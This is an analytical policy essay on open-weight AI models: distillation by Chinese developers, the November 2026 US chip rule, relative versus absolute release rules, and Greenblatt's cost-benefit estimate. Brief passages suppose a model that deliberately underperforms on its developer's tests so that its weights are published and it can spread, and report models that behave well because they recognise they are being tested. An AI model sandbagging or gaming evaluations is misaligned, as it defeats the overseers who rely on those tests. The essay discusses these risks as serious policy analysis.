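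The most serious allegation of self-interest has little support. Lawfare repeats an Axios report in which an anonymous person "close to the Trump administration" claimed that every three to five months, leading AI labs or their allies lobby the administration to ban open-weight models. Lawfare's account of the claim names no company, and "their allies" could include people the companies don't control. Amodei's denial covers only Anthropic and only bans. It doesn't address the AI Frontiers writer's earlier accusation that both Anthropic and OpenAI lobbied for developer licences and export controls on frontier models. Those measures could keep some weights from being published without banning open models as a category.

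## Can policy keep the gap open?

Policy can probably slow the mostly Chinese companies that make the best open-weight models. By late November 2026, Z.ai was behind schedule with its next flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. There is much less evidence that delays like this make open release safer.

### What determines the lag

Computing power matters most, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. AI companies use some of their computing power to train their final models, but they use most of it for experiments to find out what works.

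Better methods let a follower do more with less computing, but they shorten the lag only if they help followers more than leaders. Epoch doubts that followers invent such methods faster than leaders do, but followers can copy them. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Even a follower that understood a new method immediately, though, might need three months to train a model with it. Chinese developers also build on one another's work. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, thinks this openness helps them far more than the after-work gossip that spreads secrets in Silicon Valley.

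Developers trying to catch up also need money. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert expected Chinese open-weight developers to have trouble raising it, possibly before the end of 2026, and expected their models to show the effect three to nine months later.

The gap also depends on whether developers are willing to publish their best weights. Baidu switched to open release after R1's success, while Meta and Alibaba have shown signs of moving toward closed release. If Moonshot and Z.ai kept their next models closed, the open-weight lag would grow even if Chinese AI got no worse.

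R1 shows how much these other factors can make up for a shortage of computing. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 operations to train it, and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1. If DeepSeek had benefited only from general progress, which by MIRI's estimate halves the computing needed every eight months, catching up would have taken this long:

8 × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months

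By one measure it took 4.3 months. General progress over 4.3 months reduces the computing power needed by a factor of about 1.5, so DeepSeek must have reduced it by a further factor of about seven. Its own ideas, copied methods and distillation may all have contributed.

### How distillation works

To distil a skill, a developer writes many prompts that require it, sends them to a stronger "teacher" model and collects the answers. It discards the bad answers and trains its own "student" model to reproduce the rest. Nathan Lambert explains in *How distillation is used today* that the teacher's reasoning steps are especially valuable. Many American developers hide those steps, so distillers try to trick the model into revealing them. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) says that a teacher can also clean the student's training data and grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning,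 where a model learns by trial and error.

Answers from a closed model can be reused to train other models. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's models, according to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

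Distillation transfers some skills better than others. DeepSeek's R1 scored 97 per cent on the MATH benchmark and 72 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a science test. A much smaller Qwen model with 7 billion weights, distilled from R1, scored 93 per cent on MATH but only 49 per cent on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI calculates that distillation cut the pretraining compute student models needed several-fold on GPQA Diamond and a hundredfold or more on MATH. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that the reduction across a broad range of skills is several-fold, which would not make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

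MIRI's halving rate gives a rough idea of what such a saving is worth in months. The last column assumes faster progress, for comparison.

| Computing saved by distillation | Lag added by stopping it, if computing needs halve every 8 months | If they halve every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 4.7 months | 2.3 months |
| 3-fold | 12.7 months | 6.3 months |
| 5-fold | 18.6 months | 9.3 months |

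The real effect would be smaller, because a developer that lost access to Claude could use another teacher. Lambert notes that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model rather than the strongest one, and that open-weight models may be easier to distil from than closed ones. Chinese developers can also distil from each other, so one company's successful distillation campaign may help the rest.

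### The dispute over its importance

The US government made its fullest accusation on 8 September, in the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly used resellers to get around restrictions and shared subscriptions to save money. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

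A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

These positions may be closer than they sound. As an illustration, if distillation had given R1 a threefold saving, other advantages would need to supply only a further saving of about 2.3-fold to reach the sevenfold total. Distillation would be the largest factor, but the others would still be essential. Nobody outside DeepSeek can check how much distillation contributed.

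The agencies infer distillation's importance partly from its scale, which is weak evidence. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together made 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that MiniMax made over 13 million of them. Yet Moonshot, which made at most about 3 million, released the open-weight model that led Epoch's index in May. The comparison is rough because it counts only the campaigns Anthropic detected.

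Some of the agencies' claims are also hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. They wrote that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Moonshot announced K3 only 37 days after Fable 5 became public. Lambert thinks that left too little time for Fable 5 to have had much effect. The agencies also list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 more than six months after the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

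CNAS, a security think tank that wants stronger action, argues that competitive companies would not keep paying for distillation unless it worked, but concedes that nobody can measure the gain precisely. A proper experiment would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models do better at science and coding than at abstract puzzles, but this could be because of distillation or because developers put their limited resources into useful skills.

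In February, Lambert thought distillation probably explained a large part of the catch-up, but that its importance was falling as developers got more of their improvement from reinforcement learning. By mid-2026 he was predicting that distillation rules would not decide the balance between open and closed models.

Stopping distillation might lengthen the measured lag more than the real one. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) quotes the claim in an April White House memorandum that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but can look comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic responds that this is no longer consistently true, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample.

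### Blocking distillation

The three agencies recommended that AI companies look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. A company that wrongly suspected an honest customer could then give that customer worse answers without saying so. Detection also conflicts with privacy. Amazon's cloud service, for instance, promises not to share customers' prompts and answers with the companies whose models it hosts, so Anthropic may be unable to see distillation there.

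Governments have not agreed on what kinds of distillation to stop. Distillation is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. In April, a US House committee unanimously passed a bill to identify and punish unauthorised extraction. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a US official. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

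Company safeguards against distillation may already be having an effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion weights, in November but delayed it. One unnamed person familiar with the matter said better safeguards were partly responsible.

### The chip rule of 19 November

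Export controls had restricted sales of advanced American chips to China for years, but Chinese companies could still rent the chips in other countries. The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), says the department released a new rule to stop this workaround.

The rule's main provision, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), requires a supplier to get a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 provides about 15,800 units, so the limit is about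 760 H100s. Epoch AI expects the leading American companies to have data centres with millions of chips soon.

Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting work between data centres that share resources, because the rule counts those centres together. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, so by early December the rule had not yet forced them to stop.

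The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all overseas computing. Suppose each new Moonshot model arrives two months behind closed models, and nobody else publishes a better open-weight model in between. With a six-month interval, the lag grows from two months to eight before the next release and averages five. With a twelve-month interval, it grows to fourteen and averages eight. Other open-weight developers would shorten these lags unless the rule slowed them too.

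The same report suggests that policy might keep the gap open. A person familiar with Z.ai's plans said the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also describes pressure on Chinese developers from the chip rule and the action against distillation. But the forecasts come from unnamed people, and the companies may have an interest in making the controls look harmful. The US government may also grant licences, and other American policy works against the rule. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* notes that selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China gives its developers high-end computing they would otherwise lack.

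### Scarcity and efficiency

One objection to chip controls is that they push developers to do more with less computing power. Epoch AI thinks scarcity does encourage risky experiments with efficient methods, some of which DeepSeek has published. On 23 November, four days after the chip rule took effect, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets the model match others with 2 to 3 trillion.

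This kind of progress may not close the gap, because American companies can copy a published method and apply it with far more computing. It could still make misuse easier. Tse and colleagues expected misuse to come mainly from well-resourced groups, partly because the largest models are expensive to run. If Z.ai is right about GLM-5.4, attackers can get the same ability from a model between a quarter and three-eighths of the size, which would probably need less hardware. A control that delays a dangerous model could therefore let more people run it when it arrives.

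### Power and secrecy

A longer lag also gives more power to the leading closed companies, including Anthropic, which supports chip controls and action against distillation. These companies would keep exclusive control of new abilities for longer, and customers would wait longer for a cheap alternative. The lag would also hurt American businesses that build on Chinese open models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent US developers now build products this way.

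Lambert expects governments to resist this because they will not want such powerful tools to belong to one company or a few, and he thinks some will fund open models as a result. He also thinks a ban on open models would fail, since training a model near the frontier costs little compared with running one on a large scale. If the United States banned models above some size, another country could train them and publish the weights. A policy that widened the gap might therefore increase demand for open models, which would later close it.

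Closed companies could also widen the gap by withholding their best models, which would make those models much harder to distil. But early warning depends on someone telling the public what a new model can do. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and let selected defenders use it, so people outside the company learned of the danger. If a company withheld a model and said nothing, it could have a long lead and the public would still get almost no warning.

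Commenters in a spring 2026 forum discussion, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, estimated the gap at under two months excluding Mythos and about six months including it. A hospital that couldn't use or test Mythos benefited from the extra four months only if Anthropic or its partners shared what they had learned. Independent testing of unreleased models would help, provided the testers could publish their warnings.

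### Slower developers and safer releases

Z.ai's missed date is evidence that action against distillation can slow a Chinese developer, though only one person's account links the delay to that cause. Moonshot's expectation about the chip rule is a forecast. Neither shows that defenders would use the extra time well, or that GLM-5.5 will have better safeguards when it comes out. A company short of computing power also has less of it for safety testing.

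Doubling the lag from six months to twelve would help some defences more than others. The fastest COVID-19 vaccine took 326 days to develop, so an equally fast one would be ready for authorisation 39 days before a twelve-month lag ended, if developers knew from the start which virus to target. Hospitals would replace 3 to 10 per cent of their connected devices during the lag, instead of 2 to 5 per cent. A longer lag would not affect models that attackers have already downloaded, such as GLM-5.3.

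Blocking particular knowledge may do more for safety than slowing a developer down in general. If Anthropic's filters explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking, a closed company can delay open models' progress in a dangerous skill while leaving them useful for ordinary work. But the filters would not stop a developer from training the skill without Claude's help.

The measures aimed at China also leave American open-weight developers free to catch up. Amazon's Ergo was nearly six months behind when it came out in December, but Lambert expects American open models to start regaining users in early 2027. If an American company published the best open-weight model, the lag could shrink even while the controls held Chinese developers back.

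## Should release rules depend on the lag or on absolute capability?

A rule about releasing open weights can compare a model with other models or with a fixed level of danger. Relative rules allow release when a model is behind the frontier, when enough time has passed, or when it adds little to what people can already download. Absolute rules forbid release above a set level of dangerous ability, however far ahead closed models are. Relative rules are easier to apply, but they don't limit how dangerous a released model can be. Absolute rules need tests that reliably find dangerous models and foreign developers willing to comply.

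### Delays and comparisons

Elon Musk's xAI comes close to having a fixed delay. It opened Grok 1 in 2024 and Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when Musk called the latter its "best model last year" and promised to open Grok 3 in about six months (Jiang, *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*). TechBriefly (2026) reports that Musk confirmed six months later, in February 2026, that xAI would open Grok 3. The closed version was by then a year old. xAI tends to open a model once its successor is stable, so the delay depends on the company's product cycle and may be longer or shorter than the model's lag behind the frontier.

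The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that the leading American laboratories publish capable open-weight models at predictable intervals. In return, they would get an exemption from antitrust law, which they want so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The rule would depend partly on absolute capability, because each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

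Some developers compare a new model with existing ones, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes such a comparison in detail. The company, which released Inkling and Inkling-Small, mainly asked whether these open-weight models would add material risk beyond that of the ones people could already download. Because users can remove refusals, it trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no new help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling and found nothing that would meaningfully raise the risk.

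Thinking Machines calls this kind of finding "important but not sufficient". The company also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or how easily it can be customised, would make harmful abilities easier to use. It expects to need a different approach as its models near the frontier.

The comparison makes sense for one company deciding about one model, but it works less well as a rule for every developer.

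### How the bar falls

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call OpenAI's test for gpt-oss a "moving target". Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next comparison, even if nobody tested it properly, so the least careful developer can lower the standard for everyone else.

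Small steps also add up. Suppose a rule allows each model to be 5 per cent more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available. The Intelligence Index has had 23 record-setting open-weight models. If each of 23 releases used its full allowance, the last would be about three times as dangerous as the model that came before the first:

1.05^23 ≈ 3.1

No single developer would have broken the rule. Thinking Machines asked for a stricter standard of no material increase, but tests are too imprecise to rule out small increases.

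*Beyond the Binary* gives an example of how quickly the baseline could move. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction. That July, DeepSeek's updated open-weight R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on a set of general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure skill with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous. But if it was equally dangerous, any later developer could have published an equally dangerous model and still passed a test of added risk.

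A fixed delay doesn't limit how capable a released model can be either. A twelve-month delay would let Anthropic publish the weights of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2027, whether or not hospitals had fixed the software flaws it can exploit.

### Rules with a ceiling

Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of MIRI, described a rule based on absolute capability to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (*Evidence*, 2025) on 26 November 2025. Asked how legislators could prevent harm before it happened, he replied that a model able to help discover new drugs might also help someone create an unprecedentedly powerful bioweapon, and asked whether anyone would want such a model to be open source. He thought that publishing ever more powerful models indefinitely could make the world unstable. But he saw many benefits in openness, and said developers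 should open "all the ones we can that don't impose those risks".

He did not mention how far open models were behind closed ones. His test would allow the release of a harmless frontier model but not of a dangerous model that was two years old. MIRI had taken the same position in its 2024 reply to NTIA.

Others would apply the same safety standard to open and closed models. An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press argues that developers should have to reduce risks to acceptable levels whether or not they publish the weights, and that American safety reviews should cover both kinds of model. Amodei's call for mandatory testing is similar.

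Lawmakers also have to decide which models to test. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that obligations apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Training compute is easy to measure, but the original R1 would have fallen below both this compute threshold and SB 1047's. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may get cheaper to train and that a threshold based on capability may then make more sense.

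### Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths a year

In June 2025, Ryan Greenblatt considered whether one such ceiling was worth campaigning for. Anthropic had just said it could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons of mass destruction. Greenblatt expected other companies to have equally capable models soon, if they didn't already. He estimated that publishing the weights of such models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. He still concluded that people mainly worried about AI takeover should not campaign against it.

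An expected number of deaths is the number who would die in a disaster multiplied by its probability, so most years might pass with no deaths at all. Greenblatt put the toll of COVID-19 at about 30 million and thought these models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. At exactly 0.1, the calculation is:

0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 expected deaths a year

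For pandemics the size of COVID-19 to account for all 100,000 deaths, the chance of one would have to rise by a third of a percentage point. Greenblatt doesn't break down the rest, but he stresses that some pandemics could be far worse than others, and that one well-publicised attack might inspire more, as happens with mass shootings in the United States. He compares open release with a world where nobody publishes such weights and closed models have good safeguards. If criminals can easily get the same help from closed models, open release adds fewer deaths.

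Greenblatt then valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, so 100,000 deaths a year would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. To offset that, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1 to 1 per cent more than offering the same models as closed services. He doubted that it would, so on these grounds alone he thought release would do more harm than good.

Greenblatt changed his verdict because of the risk of losing control of AI. He thought open weights help outside researchers with safety work and make the public more aware of what AI can do, which might help prevent other disasters, such as a coup carried out with AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 30 per cent and the expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20 per cent of humanity.

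With a world population of 8 billion, that is 1.6 billion expected deaths, or 16,000 times the yearly toll from bioweapons made with the help of open-weight models. A year of open release would therefore prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the 1.6 billion by more than one part in 16,000. For someone who expected AI to kill 0.1 per cent of humanity, the reduction would have to be more than one part in 80, which is much harder to believe.

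These numbers also make the argument fragile. Greenblatt accepts that open weights could help outsiders make AI more powerful, which he thinks is probably bad. If that extra progress raised the larger toll by one part in 16,000, it would do as much harm as the bioweapons. So his conclusion depends mainly on whether open weights help safety research more than they speed up dangerous progress, and nobody can measure either effect that precisely.

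Greenblatt did not endorse these releases. He called them "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and thought it would be aggressive for a company to decide on release without an impartial and legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly. His advice was about how safety groups should use their influence. Open models are popular, and he thought fighting them would use up a lot of that influence. He preferred that the groups press companies to keep their existing safety promises, test their models properly, remove virology from the training data of open models and support checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

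### What would change the verdict

Greenblatt named several developments that would change his assessment:

| Development | Effect on his view of open release |
|---|---|
| Models make algorithmic progress about 1.5 times faster | Probably harmful |
| Models can survive and copy themselves without human help | Probably harmful |
| Models greatly speed up research on new bioweapons | Probably harmful, though he is less certain |
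| A release reveals major advances that rivals don't know | Harmful |
| Companies give outside safety researchers much better access | Much smaller benefit |
| Governments and companies can be trusted to handle later risks well | Probably not worth the deaths |
| Researchers largely solve alignment | Perhaps beneficial even for very capable models, depending on bioweapons |

The first four rows amount to a higher ceiling than the one he declined to campaign for, and none of them depends on how many months open models are behind closed ones.

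danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, argues that open-weight models were not close to improving themselves in November 2026. They were too weak, and smaller companies lacked the computing power. The best models inside the leading companies were far ahead at AI research, and the gap was probably widening. This suggests that open models had not reached the first row, although danielms doesn't measure their effect on algorithmic progress and works for a company that serves open-weight models.

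Greenblatt doubted that anyone would need to campaign even for the higher ceiling, because he guessed that large companies and governments would not want to publish such capable models. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3, whose hacking skills are similar to Mythos Preview's, is a reason to doubt that guess, though hacking is not on his list.

Some readers thought Greenblatt had overestimated the benefit to safety research. One reader found few safety studies that used the full versions of DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Researchers mostly used much smaller models, with 8 or 32 billion weights. If so, developers could publish small models and keep the largest ones closed without losing much research. Small models would take longer to become useful to bioterrorists, and filtering biology out of their training would put off fewer customers. One reply was that researchers would use larger models more as the tools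 for handling them improved. The objection is serious because the research benefit is one of only two things Greenblatt sets against the deaths.

Readers also disagreed about the expected harm. One thought 0.1 per cent was too low. Another pointed out that terrorists could already do enormous damage cheaply without bioweapons, but rarely try. Greenblatt agreed that the risk is much lower because such people are rare, but said a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify probabilities as small as his.

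Another objection concerned loss of control itself. A dangerous model might deliberately do badly on its developer's tests so that the developer would publish its weights, and it could then spread across the internet. Greenblatt's higher ceiling would not prevent this, because the developer would believe the model was below the ceiling.

### The same ceiling with three different lags

Suppose a closed model becomes able to help amateurs make bioweapons on 5 December 2026. An absolute rule forbids publishing the weights of any model with that ability, while a relative rule allows publication once closed models have had the ability for six months. The last column assumes that there is no rule, that developers publish as soon as they catch up, and that Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 deaths a year is right.

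| Lag | Open developer catches up | Absolute rule | Six-month rule | Expected deaths by 5 December 2028 with no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5 April 2027 | Withhold | Release on 5 June 2027 | 167,000 |
| 8 months | 5 August 2027 | Withhold | Release | 133,000 |
| 12 months | 5 December 2027 | Withhold | Release | 100,000 |

The absolute rule leads to the same decision whatever the lag, because the open model has the same dangerous ability in every row. The lag only determines when someone has to apply the rule. That timing still matters to the people at risk, since an extra eight months of lag would avoid about 67,000 expected deaths by the end of 2028. But once the weights are public, expected deaths per year are the same in every row.

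The answer would change if someone built a good enough defence in the meantime. Suppose that takes ten months, until 5 October 2027. A rule based on the harm a model could do, given existing defences, would allow release from then on. The developers who caught up in April and August would have to wait until that date, while the one who caught up in December could release immediately. If the work took fifteen months, all three would have to wait. This rule keeps the useful part of the argument from preparation time, but makes release depend on the defence itself, which a regulator can inspect.

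Thinking Machines also says that a model too risky to publish today may become less risky as defences improve. It has not yet said how it would measure those defences or what evidence would justify each step towards release.

### Partial access

An absolute rule need not keep a model from everyone outside the company. The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank behind *Beyond the Binary*, proposes several levels of access:

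| Model | Access |
|---|---|
| Low risk by an agreed standard | Anyone can download the weights |
| Above a safety threshold, with clear scientific benefit | Approved researchers can download the weights |
| Unsafe to hand out, but useful for study | Researchers work with the model in a controlled environment without getting the weights |
| Too dangerous for any level of open access | Closed |

The think tank raises the last row as a possibility and accepts that it might be the safest course. It wants AI safety institutes to set the thresholds with specialists in fields such as biosecurity, and thinks many existing models would remain open. The approved downloads follow the example of medical databases such as UK Biobank, which share sensitive records only with vetted researchers.

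One weakness of the comparison with medical records is that weights given only to approved researchers can still leak, as LLaMA's did. For a model that could help start a pandemic, a single leak would defeat the purpose of restricting access. The controlled environment is safer, and it could provide some of the research benefit Greenblatt hoped for from open weights.

Thinking Machines describes another intermediate step, its Tinker service, which lets customers retrain a model hosted on the company's servers. Retraining makes misuse easier than ordinary use does, but because the model stays on those servers, the company can monitor what customers do and withdraw their access.

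### Finding out which models are dangerous

Every rule based on absolute capability depends on someone recognising that a model has crossed the threshold. In June 2025, several widely available models already outscored expert virologists on a test of practical virology. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 35 per cent chance that one of them, OpenAI's o3, was above companies' own danger thresholds if testers brought out its full ability, but no public test could settle the question.

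Experts also disagree about which kind of AI system to assess. *Beyond the Binary* compares two American reports on AI and biological weapons. The National Academies of Sciences studied specialised design tools and found that they could not yet produce a pandemic pathogen by themselves. RAND, a research organisation, studied general language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert-level performance in biology. Both thought an attacker would still need substantial expertise, but RAND's findings suggest setting a limit much sooner.

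Testing may get harder as models improve, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested. Bourgon told the Canadian committee that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which threatens the validity of all safety evaluations.

Even a fairly good test can fail when many developers use it. Suppose it wrongly passes one dangerous model in ten, and ten developers each submit one. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous model gets through is:

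1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 per cent

A single mistaken release of a model above the capability threshold is enough to make that model permanently available, because nobody can recall the weights. Developers could reduce this risk by releasing only models that fall well below the threshold, but they would then withhold some harmless models.

A relative rule that depends on risk still requires developers to test for dangerous abilities. Thinking Machines had to run such tests on Inkling before comparing it with other models. A fixed delay requires no such tests, but only because it doesn't depend on what the model can do.

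### Developers in other countries

In *6 months to live for open models* (July 2026), Lambert expected the US government to ban or indefinitely delay open-weight models meaningfully more capable than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. He thought such a ban would fail unless China adopted it too, because American companies would lose access to the models while criminals could still easily get them. He thought only a global agreement could limit the capability of open models, and that the world was not close to one.

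Bourgon draws a different conclusion from the same difficulty. He told the committee that a country or company that slows down alone does little to stop others from building a dangerous system. MIRI therefore wants governments to prepare the technical and legal means to verify and enforce an international agreement, so that they can restrict the most powerful AI if they find the political will.

China's position leaves some room for this. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that when Xi Jinping called for openness in July, he also called for "security and controllability". Since 2023, China has promised in its generative AI regulations to give development and security equal emphasis. Webster concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. If Amodei is right about China's interest in preventing biological weapons, that may be the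 easiest place to start.

Without an agreement, an absolute rule tends to become a relative one. Suppose the United States forbids open models above some level of hacking ability, and Z.ai then publishes one. Keeping an equally capable American model private would then protect very few people. It would also deprive defenders of a tool, which is the objection to prohibition in the July letter that Microsoft published. The government would be under pressure to allow the American model because it added little risk, and the limit would rise to whatever level the least cautious country had reached.

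It could still refuse to let American developers go beyond that level. The first model to give the public a dangerous ability would have to meet the absolute standard. For a model that only matched what people could already download, the developer would have to show that releasing it added no material risk. These rules would not stop Z.ai from raising the level again, but fewer developers would be able to do so.
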